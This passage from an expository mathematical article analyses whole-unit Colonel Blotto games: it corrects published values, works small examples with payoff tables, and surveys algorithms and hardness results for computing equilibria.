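Dziubiński prints the larger of R and K − R here, the same slip as in his value for the constrained General Lotto game. The larger number gives 8/18 for this game, which is more than B has to concede, and leads him to remark that A can sometimes earn more than 1 − B/A. With the smaller number, the bonus exceeds the loss from A's leftover units only if B is below A/max(R, K − R). This bound is never more than 2m + 1, the smallest odd budget in the range, so A never earns more than 1 − B/A here. A earns exactly 1 − B/A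 if R is half of K and B is 2m + 1, as in B(6,3;4), where the value is 1/2.

Parity makes B's units unequal in worth. With 9 units for A on four battlefields, the values in ninety-sixths are:

| B's units | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value × 96 | 52 | 42 | 30 | 20 | 8 |

A unit that makes B's budget odd lowers A's payoff by 10/96, and a unit that makes it even lowers A's payoff by 12/96.

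Dziubiński's proof leaves out six games on three battlefields: B(7,5;3), B(13,9;3), B(13,11;3), B(19,13;3), B(19,15;3) and B(19,17;3). A's strategy from the proof is infeasible there, as explained earlier, but A may have another that does as well. In B(7,5;3) it does. If A shuffles ⟨3,3,1⟩ or ⟨3,2,2⟩ with equal probability, the payoffs in ninths are:

| A's strategy | B: ⟨5,0,0⟩ | B: ⟨4,1,0⟩ | B: ⟨3,2,0⟩ | B: ⟨3,1,1⟩ | B: ⟨2,2,1⟩ |
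|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨3,3,1⟩ | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ⟨3,2,2⟩ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| The mixture | 3 | 5/2 | 5/2 | 7/2 | 9/2 |

A can guarantee 5/18, and B can hold A to that amount by choosing ⟨4,1,0⟩ or ⟨3,2,0⟩ with equal probability and assigning the numbers to the battlefields at random. The corrected formula also gives 5/18. For the other five games, V₀ is a lower bound that A can guarantee, and the corrected formula gives an upper bound that B can enforce. The two bounds are very close; in B(13,9;3), for example, the value lies between 54/180 and 55/180.

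### When B has very few units

The value is 1 if B has fewer than m units, as shown earlier.

With exactly m units, B can still hope for a tie by sending them all to one battlefield chosen at random. Suppose A puts m + 1 units on R battlefields, also chosen at random, and m on the other K − R. A wins every battlefield that B leaves empty. On the one B attacks, the players tie with probability (K − R)/K, and otherwise A wins. A tie costs A one battlefield's score, or 1/K of the payoff, so A earns

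1 − (K − R)/K².

In B(3,1;2), A plays (2,1) or (1,2) and B plays (1,0) or (0,1). A's payoff is 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the value is 3/4. Dziubiński starts from an equivalent expression but simplifies it to R/K². The simplification must be a slip, because it gives 0 for B(2,1;2), where the value is 1/2.

The formula itself also fails in some larger games, even without the slip. In B(9,3;3), it gives 2/3, which A can guarantee with (3,3,3). But if B always sends its 3 units to a random battlefield, A can do better with ⟨4,4,1⟩. Two of A's battlefields then beat an attack by B, and only one loses to it, so A earns (2 + 1/3)/3 = 7/9. B has to mix in another allocation. In ninths, the payoffs of the two allocations that A needs are:

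| A's unordered allocation | B: ⟨3,0,0⟩ | B: ⟨2,1,0⟩ | B: ⟨1,1,1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨4,4,1⟩ | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| ⟨3,3,3⟩ | 6 | 9 | 9 |

When A has 9 units and B has 3 on three battlefields, the value is 3/4. A guarantees this payoff by playing ⟨4,4,1⟩ with probability 3/4 and ⟨3,3,3⟩ otherwise, assigning the numbers to battlefields at random. B holds A to 3/4 by playing ⟨3,0,0⟩ with probability 3/4 and ⟨2,1,0⟩ otherwise, also in random order. Against this mix, A earns exactly 3/4 with either ⟨4,4,1⟩ or ⟨3,3,3⟩ and less with any of the ten other allocations.

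The value is also higher than 1 − (K − R)/K² whenever m and K − R are both at least 3. A can cut one battlefield from m units to 1 and use the m − 1 units saved to raise at least two others from m to m + 1. If B sends its whole force to a random battlefield, A's change turns one possible tie into a loss and at least two into wins. Only this random attack could hold A to the formula, because any allocation that divides B's force loses on every battlefield against an even spread. When m or K − R is at most 2, A has no such improvement and the formula holds.

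### What changes with a divisible resource

When the resource is divisible, the payoffs are known for every pair of budgets. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) credits this result to Brian Roberson's 2006 work. Paarporn and Marden call it the breakthrough after more than fifty years in which Gross and Wagner's two-battlefield solution remained the state of the art. In *The Colonel Blotto game*, Roberson split the problem into finding the marginal distributions and finding a coupling for them.

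If B has at least 2A/K units, the value is 1 − B/A. A sends each battlefield an amount spread uniformly between 0 and 2A/K. B leaves a battlefield empty with probability 1 − B/A and otherwise draws an amount from the same range. B's strategy occasionally puts nearly 2A/K units on one battlefield, so B cannot play it with a smaller budget. The whole-unit game requires B ≥ 2m for the same reason, since E(m) sometimes puts 2m units on one battlefield.

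*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) found that, among human players, the weaker side left a random subset of battlefields empty, while the stronger side sent random but positive amounts to all of them. The whole-unit strategies often look similar. In B(9,4;3), for example, A never leaves a battlefield empty, while B leaves each one empty more than half the time.

A player with a smaller budget than 2A/K can instead pick two battlefields at random and divide everything between them, with every split equally likely. This holds A to

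1 − 4/K + 4A/(K²B),

which is more than 1 − B/A. Take 4 units against 2 on three battlefields. A's expected score from sending x units, for x above 0 and up to 2, is (2x − 1)/3, so A earns at most (8 − 3)/9 = 5/9. A can come as close to 5/9 as it likes by sending a sliver more than 2 units to a random battlefield and splitting the rest uniformly at random between the other two.

The value of the same game with whole units is only 4/9. A can't send slightly more than 2 units, and if it sends 3, only one unit is left for the other two battlefields. Finer units bring the value closer to 5/9, but slowly. B(6,3;3) and B(8,4;3), in which A also has twice as many units as B, both have value 13/27. By the budget ranges Dziubiński quotes from Roberson, the value with a divisible resource is 1 − B/A only when B is at least 2A/K. His comparison with the divisible resource uses that expression throughout,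 so it understates the effect of indivisibility in games such as B(4,2;3).

With three or more battlefields and a divisible resource, A can always guarantee at least 1 − B/A. The whole-unit formulas for B ≥ 2m never give more than that, so whole units don't help A in those games. When B ≤ m, whole units can lower A's payoff substantially. With 10 units against 3 on three battlefields, A could win every battlefield by sending 3⅓ units to each if units were divisible. With whole units, A has only one unit left after putting 3 on each battlefield, and the value is 7/9.

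### Two battlefields

The game with two battlefields has a complete solution for whole units, which Dziubiński credits to a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues. The solution is easiest to follow in terms of A's lead, d = A − B.

Suppose A sends x units to the first battlefield and B sends y. A wins the first if x is greater than y and the second if x is less than y + d, so A wins both if x is strictly between y and y + d. If x equals y or y + d, A wins one and ties the other. Otherwise, each player wins one and A's payoff is 0. A has to choose x without knowing y, but a larger lead d gives A more values of x that win both.

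Let k be A/d rounded down. If d is at least 2 and A + 1 is not a multiple of d, the value is 1/k. B can choose y from 0, d, 2d, ..., (k − 1)d with equal probability. These numbers are d apart, so any x either wins both battlefields against at most one of them or ties on one battlefield against at most two, and A earns at most 1/k. A can choose x from d − 1, 2d − 1, ..., kd − 1 with equal probability. For any y, either one of these numbers wins both battlefields or two of them tie on one, so A earns at least 1/k.

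In B(7,4;2), d is 3 and k is 2. A plays (2,5) or (5,2), and B plays (0,4) or (3,1). A wins both battlefields if it guesses B's allocation correctly and gets 0 otherwise, so the value is 1/2.

If A + 1 is a multiple of d, the last of A's numbers only ties against y = B, so B gains a little and the value is halfway between 1/k and 1/(k + 1). In B(5,3;2), d and k are both 2, so the value is (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 5/12. A sends 1, 2, 3 or 4 units to the first battlefield with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and B sends 0, 1, 2 or 3 units with the same probabilities.

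A lead of one unit is a separate case because A can never win both battlefields. The value is then 1/A if A is even and 1/(A + 1) if A is odd. For example, B(3,2;2) and B(4,3;2) both have value 1/4.

With a divisible resource, the same argument shows that the value is 1/k for every positive lead, because A can choose numbers with a little slack between them. Whole units lower A's payoff only if A + 1 is a multiple of d, and they don't lower it if d is 1 and A is even. *Waging simple wars* (Macdonell and Mastronardi, 2015) describes all the equilibria of the divisible game with two battlefields, including when the battlefields have different values.

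### Budgets without a formula

For three or more battlefields, Dziubiński lists the budgets from m + 1 to 2⌈A/K⌉ − 3 as the main unsolved range, where ⌈A/K⌉ is A/K rounded up. In this range B has too few units for E(m), but too many for A to rely on an even spread, because B can put m + 1 on one battlefield and win it. The case B = m is also unsolved when m and K − R are both at least 3. With 120 units for A on six battlefields, the formulas therefore cover every B except those from 20 to 37.

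The missing formula does not prevent anyone from solving a single game. B(7,3;3) is the smallest example on three battlefields. In ninths, A's payoffs are:

| A's unordered allocation | B: ⟨3,0,0⟩ | B: ⟨2,1,0⟩ | B: ⟨1,1,1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨7,0,0⟩ | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| ⟨6,1,0⟩ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| ⟨5,2,0⟩ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ⟨4,3,0⟩ | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| ⟨5,1,1⟩ | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| ⟨4,2,1⟩ | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| ⟨3,3,1⟩ | 5 | 6 | 6 |
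| ⟨3,2,2⟩ | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The largest number in the first column is 5, so B can hold A to at most 5/9 by sending all 3 units to a random battlefield. A can guarantee 5/9 by assigning the numbers in ⟨4,2,1⟩ or ⟨3,3,1⟩ to the battlefields at random, so the value is 5/9.

If A has one more unit, ⟨4,3,1⟩ earns exactly 6/9 against each of B's three unordered allocations, and no allocation earns more than 6/9 against ⟨3,0,0⟩, so the value of B(8,3;3) is 2/3. V₀ is 5/9 for the previous game, which is exact, and 11/18 for this one, which is too low. When K does not divide A, V₀ is always a lower bound, because A has a strategy that guarantees V₀ whatever B's budget is. When K divides A, and A and K are both even or both odd, 1 − B/A is a lower bound for the same reason.

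How irregular the value becomes is easiest to see by fixing B = 3 and K = 3 and giving A one unit at a time:

| A's units | Value | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | equal budgets |
| 4 | 2/9 | formula for odd B |
| 5 | 7/18 | formula for odd B |
| 6 | 13/27 | payoff table, because three odd numbers cannot add up to 6 |
| 7 | 5/9 | payoff table |
| 8 | 2/3 | payoff table |
| 9 | 3/4 | payoff table, because the formula for B = m fails |
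| 10 | 7/9 | formula for B = m |
| 11 | 8/9 | formula for B = m |
| 12 | 1 | B is less than m |

Each extra unit helps A, but the tenth adds only 1/36, while the eleventh adds 1/9, four times as much. With 10 units, A can put 4 on one battlefield and 3 on each of the other two, which is hardly better than the mixture it had with 9. The eleventh unit leaves only one battlefield where B can still tie.

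## Computing an equilibrium when no formula is known

The two linear programs from the existence proof can in principle solve any single game, but with 120 units on six battlefields, A's program has 234 million variables, one per allocation. Dziubiński traces the search for a better method to 1962, when Beale and Heselden approximated Blotto by an auxiliary game in which players meet their budgets only on average. In 1968 Eisen and Le Mat wrote a computer program that combined part of this approach with fictitious play. The first exact method that scales to large games appeared in 2016.

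### Optimising over marginals

Only the marginals affect the payoff, so A can search over tables of marginal probabilities instead, which have just 726 entries in this game. Some mixture of actual allocations must produce the table, and the table must give A an expected payoff of at least u against every allocation of B's. A wants the largest u for which such a table exists.

Both conditions are linear, but each amounts to an exponentially long list of inequalities. Ahmadinejad and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, which solves a linear program without listing every inequality. The method starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a solution and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, that inequality rules out part of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller one. The method therefore needs only a procedure that either confirms that a given table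 satisfies every inequality or finds one that it violates.

For the payoff conditions, this procedure is a search for B's best response. A's table determines how much B would score by sending s units to battlefield k. Let D(k,t) be the most that B can score on the first k battlefields with t units. Then

D(k, t) is the largest value, over s from 0 to t, of D(k − 1, t − s) plus the score of s units on battlefield k.

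Filling in these numbers one battlefield at a time is called dynamic programming. Even if B had 120 units on six battlefields, it would take at most 44,286 additions, about one for every 5,300 allocations. If B's best allocation leaves A with at least u, the table satisfies all the payoff conditions. Otherwise, the table violates the condition for that allocation.

The same calculation shows whether real allocations can produce the table. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver published a theorem in 1981 that turns a method for maximising every linear function over a set of this kind into a test of whether a point belongs to the set. Here a single allocation always attains the maximum, and dynamic programming finds it. The theorem also gives a way to convert the best table back into a mixed strategy that uses at most one more allocation than the table has entries, so A needs at most 727 of its 234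 million allocations.

The running time is polynomial in the number of battlefields and the number of units. It is not polynomial in the number of digits in the budget, but even writing down a single marginal distribution for 120 units takes 121 probabilities. Later papers give the running time as N¹²K⁴ or N¹³K¹⁴ for K battlefields and budgets of up to N units. With 120 units on six battlefields, the smaller bound is about 10²⁸ steps, so the algorithm is unusable in practice.

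### The layered graph

*Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) replaced the exponentially long list with a short one by adding variables. It later appeared in a journal as *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games*.

Picture a player filling the battlefields in order. The node (k,t) stands for the situation in which the player has dealt with k battlefields and spent t units. An arrow from (k − 1, t) to (k, t + s) means sending s units to battlefield k. Every allocation of N units is then a route from (0,0) to (K,N), and every such route is an allocation. For 3 units on two battlefields, the graph looks like this, with each arrow labelled by the number of units it sends and the unreachable nodes left out:

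```
          +--0--> (1,0) --3--+
          |                  |
          +--1--> (1,1) --2--+
(0,0) ----+                  +----> (2,3)
          +--2--> (1,2) --1--+
          |                  |
          +--3--> (1,3) --0--+
```

A mixed strategy becomes a flow in which an allocation played with probability p adds p along its route. The total flow out of (0,0) is 1, and at every intermediate node the flow in equals the flow out. Every nonnegative flow that satisfies these few equations comes from some mixed strategy, so the equations and nonnegativity replace the whole list of conditions on the marginals.

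To recover the strategy from the flow, we pick any route with positive flow on all its arrows. The smallest flow on the route is the probability of the allocation it represents. We subtract this amount from every arrow on the route and repeat with the remaining flow. Each round empties at least one arrow, so there are at most as many rounds as arrows. For example, if the flow is 1/2 through (1,1) and 1/4 through each of (1,2) and (1,3), the player plays (1,2) with probability 1/2, and (2,1) and (3,0) with probability 1/4 each.

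With two or three battlefields, a flow determines the mixed strategy. With four or more, routes can meet at a node, and the flow then doesn't determine which first part goes with which second part. For example, in an even mixture of (2,0,2,0) and (0,2,0,2), both routes pass through node (2,2), because each allocation has spent 2 units after two battlefields. From this flow, the procedure might instead return an even mixture of (2,0,0,2) and (0,2,2,0). Both mixtures have the same marginals, so they give the same expected payoff against any opposing strategy.

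To handle B's many allocations, Behnezhad and colleagues write the dynamic program for B's best response into the linear program. B's scores are linear in A's flow, so they can appear in the constraints. A linear program cannot take a maximum directly, so the constraints require D(k,t) to be at least as large as each option. Minimizing the final number, D(K,B), then makes it equal to what B's best response earns.

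The flow above, used by A in B(3,2;2), gives B these scores:

| Units B sends | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First battlefield | −1 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| Second battlefield | −3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |

B's total is −1/2 with (2,0) or (0,2) and −3/4 with (1,1), so D(2,2) is −1/2. Dividing by the two battlefields gives B a payoff of −1/4, so the flow guarantees A a payoff of 1/4, which is the value of the game.

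The numbers of variables and constraints both grow like N²K. For 120 units on six battlefields, 29,766 arrows lie on a complete route, so ordinary software can easily solve the games that no formula covers, where B has 20 to 37 units.

Behnezhad and colleagues also argue that no linear program can do much better. Call an arrow long if it sends more than half of the units. No route contains two long arrows, because together they would exceed the budget. By a theorem of Mihalis Yannakakis, any linear description therefore needs at least as many inequalities as there are long arrows on complete routes. With three or more battlefields, that number also grows like N²K. This bound applies only to descriptions of the flows. A program that described the marginals without using flows might be smaller. For two battlefields it is, because one probability for each of the N + 1 allocations is enough.

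The program is much faster than the ellipsoid method, though it slows down quickly as games grow. Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2018), in *Efficient computation of approximate equilibria in discrete Colonel Blotto games*, timed it on larger games than its inventors had:

| Battlefields | Units | Time | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 against 20 | 4 seconds | Behnezhad and colleagues |
| 10 | 30 against 30 | 31 seconds | Behnezhad and colleagues |
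| 20 | 30 against 30 | 9 minutes | Behnezhad and colleagues |
| 20 | 60 against 50 | 42 minutes | Vu and colleagues |
| 35 | 60 against 50 | 2 hours 51 minutes | Vu and colleagues |
| 50 | 120 against 100 | over 1.5 days | Vu and colleagues |

These are times on small machines from 2016 and 2018, with 8 GB of memory each.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Suppose the game is zero-sum and A's payoff in the ε-equilibrium is h. B cannot push this payoff below h − ε by switching, so A's strategy guarantees at least h − ε. A cannot raise it above h + ε, so B's strategy holds A to at most h + ε. The value of the game is therefore within ε of h, and each player's strategy guarantees that player a payoff within 2ε of the best that player can guarantee. Pairing A's strategy from one ε-equilibrium with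 B's from another still limits the gain from switching, but to 4ε rather than ε.

An ε-equilibrium need not resemble an exact one. A player with 120 units on six battlefields could follow an optimal strategy 99% of the time, put every unit on one battlefield the other 1%, and give up at most 0.02 in expected payoff, although no equilibrium uses that allocation. Whether ε is small enough also depends on the size of the game's value. The value of B(120,119;6) is 1/120, so a computed payoff that could be off by 0.01 is not precise enough to show that A has an advantage.

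Vu and colleagues use the divisible game to get an approximate strategy with little computation. Each player draws a separate amount for every battlefield from that game's optimal marginals, then scales the amounts to fit the budget. To get whole numbers that still add up to the budget, the player rounds the running totals and sends the differences between them. For example, amounts of 4.1, 3.7 and 2.2 have running totals of 4.1, 7.8 and 10, which round to 4, 8 and 10, so the player sends 4, 4 and 2. Vu and colleagues prove that the error, as a share of the total value, shrinks as both the number of battlefields and the number of units per battlefield grow. With 20 battlefields and budgets of 60 and 50, the payoffs differed from the exact ones by less than 1% of the total value, and checking this took half a second instead of 42 minutes. There is no reason to expect the method to be accurate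 with six battlefields.

*Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) approximates an equilibrium to any desired accuracy, for any budgets, by simulating repeated play. Both players follow the multiplicative weights rule. Every allocation has a weight, which is multiplied by a constant factor for each battlefield the allocation would have won in past rounds and divided by the same factor for each one it would have lost. In each round, a player draws an allocation with probability proportional to its weight.

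Written out like this, the rule needs 234 million weights. But an allocation's past score is a sum over battlefields, so its weight is a product with one factor per battlefield. Take A in B(3,2;2) after one round in which B played (2,0), and let the constant be 2, which is much larger than one would use in practice. A's factors are:

| Units A sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First battlefield | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
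| Second battlefield | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The allocations (3,0), (2,1), (1,2) and (0,3) have weights 2, 2, 1 and 1. To draw one in proportion to its weight, A needs the sum of all the weights, which is 6, and how much of it comes from each choice on the first battlefield. Dynamic programming computes both without listing allocations. The total weight f(k,t) of all ways to spend t units on k battlefields is the sum over s of f(k − 1, t − s) times the factor for s units on the k-th battlefield. A then draws the number of units for one battlefield, subtracts it from the budget, and moves on to the next. Here A sends 3 units to the first battlefield with probability 2/6.

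Multiplicative weights bounds each player's regret, which is how much more the best fixed allocation would have earned over the same rounds. After T rounds with N possible allocations, the regret per round is at most a constant times √(log N / T). Suppose this is at most ε for both players, and let each player's mixed strategy be the frequencies with which they used their allocations. Then no allocation of A's earns more than A's average payoff plus ε against B's mixed strategy, and no allocation of B's holds A's mixed strategy below that average minus ε. So each player's mixed strategy guarantees a payoff within 2ε of the value.

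The number of rounds depends on the number of allocations only through its logarithm, which is about 19 for 120 units on six battlefields. An accuracy of ε = 0.01 therefore takes some constant times 190,000 rounds, and each halving of ε quadruples the number of rounds.

Beaglehole and colleagues give a faster algorithm for budgets that are very large compared with the number of battlefields. Because sending more units never lowers the score on a battlefield, step functions with few steps approximate the totals f(k,t) well, so the algorithm doesn't have to go through every number of units. If the maximum payoff is fixed, the running time grows like K⁴(log N)⁴/ε⁶, where N is now the larger budget. Doubling the budgets therefore adds little to the running time, while reducing ε tenfold makes it a million times longer.

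### Why a fine grid does not solve the divisible game

Cutting a divisible resource into small units and solving the resulting whole-unit game can fail to give even an approximate equilibrium of the original game, however small the units are. Bichler and Ghosh showed this in November 2026 with a game on two battlefields. For arbitrarily small units, its whole-unit version has an exact equilibrium in which one player could gain 1/12 of the total value by switching to an allocation that is not in whole units.

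B(30,20;2) behaves in the same way. Its value is 1/3, and A has this optimal strategy:

| A's allocation | Probability | Payoff to A against (9,11) | Against (10,10) | Against (9.5,10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9,21) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (15,15) | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (20,10) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (25,5) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected payoff | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

No whole-unit allocation by B holds A's payoff below 1/3. But if B may split a unit, (9.5,10.5) beats both 9 on the first battlefield and 10 on the second, which cuts A's payoff to 1/6 and raises B's expected share of the battlefields by 1/12. In whole units, B would have to send 10 and 11, one more unit than it has. Using finer units doesn't remove this weakness. With 300 units against 200, A can play (99,201), (150,150), (200,100) and (250,50) with the same probabilities as before, and B can exploit that mix with (99.5,100.5).

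Sending 9, 19 or 29 units to the first battlefield with equal probability is also optimal for A and avoids the flaw. Both strategies are optimal in the whole-unit game, so a computer that solves only that game may return either one.

Bichler and Ghosh's own algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium of the divisible game, for any budgets and any battlefield values that the players share, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the input length. It works from the amounts a strategy actually uses instead of an even grid. Against a strategy with finitely many amounts per battlefield, the opponent only needs to match one of them or go just above it. The opponent can go just above several of them whenever they add up to strictly less than the budget. In the example, 9 and 10 add up to 19 and B has 20, so B can go just above both. Checking this condition instead of counting grid steps gives a finite game that misses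 no profitable deviation.

They keep that game small by rounding each amount down to one of about 1/ε quantiles of its marginal distribution, and they show that a player loses little by doing this. Rounding down never exceeds the budget, and it changes the probabilities only slightly even where it changes the amounts a lot. Multiplicative weights and dynamic programming then solve the finite game approximately. When the ratio of the smaller budget to the larger is at least twice the largest battlefield's share of the total value, they can compute an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of battlefields.

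### Where efficient algorithms run out

All these algorithms for finding Nash equilibria require two players with opposed interests. Without that condition, a Blotto game can be as hard to solve as any finite two-player game. Suppose each battlefield can have any payoff table, separately for each player. If both players have 9 units to divide between two battlefields, each has ten allocations, one for each number of units sent to the first. Let the first battlefield have the payoffs of any ten-by-ten game, and let the second always give zero. The Blotto game is then the same as that ten-by-ten game. Ahmadinejad and colleagues note that finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for finding Nash equilibria in every finite two-player game, and no such algorithm is known.

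This construction uses payoff tables that don't resemble a battle, since an extra unit may hurt the player who sends it. Pollatos and Kontogiannis ruled out such tables in October 2026. They require that a player's payoff on a battlefield never falls when the player sends more units and never rises when the opponent does, and that it takes at most four different levels as the player's own number of units varies. The problem is still PPAD-hard with two battlefields, even for ε-approximate equilibria, if ε has to shrink polynomially as the games grow. With more battlefields, two payoff levels are enough to make it hard.

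They also found a class of two-player games between this one and the zero-sum case that remains tractable. The class is defined by the table that gives the sum of the two players' payoffs for every pair of allocations. The table's rank is the number of linearly independent rows it has, which is 0 in a zero-sum game because every entry is zero. For any fixed rank, their algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the budgets, the number of battlefields and 1/ε.

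Equilibria can be hard to compute with more than two players, even under the ordinary rule that the largest force wins. In September 2026, Bichler and Ghosh proved that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games in which many players value the battlefields differently and split ties equally, even if every player has only three units. The result holds for ε that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of players. A player with three units has few allocations, so the difficulty comes from how the players' incentives depend on one another, rather than from large strategy sets as in the two-player game.

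That proof uses a new player for each variable of the problem it encodes, so it left open whether an equilibrium could be computed efficiently when the number of players is fixed. Pollatos and Kontogiannis showed that the problem is hard even with five players. In their construction, two players' allocations represent the moves of an arbitrary two-player game, and the other three players keep them from using any other allocations.

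Simulated play still works with many players, but it leads to something weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their allocations independently. Beaglehole and colleagues obtain an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the allocations may depend on one another, as if a coordinator drew them together. No player gains much by committing in advance to a fixed allocation instead of following the coordinator.

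Small changes to the rules can make the problem easy again. If every player who ties for the largest force collects the battlefield's full value, Pollatos and Kontogiannis find an exact pure equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of digits of the budgets. If ties split the value and every player has a single unit, a pure equilibrium is easy to find because each player picks one battlefield, and the payoff from it depends only on how many others picked it. Bichler and Ghosh leave open the case of two units each.
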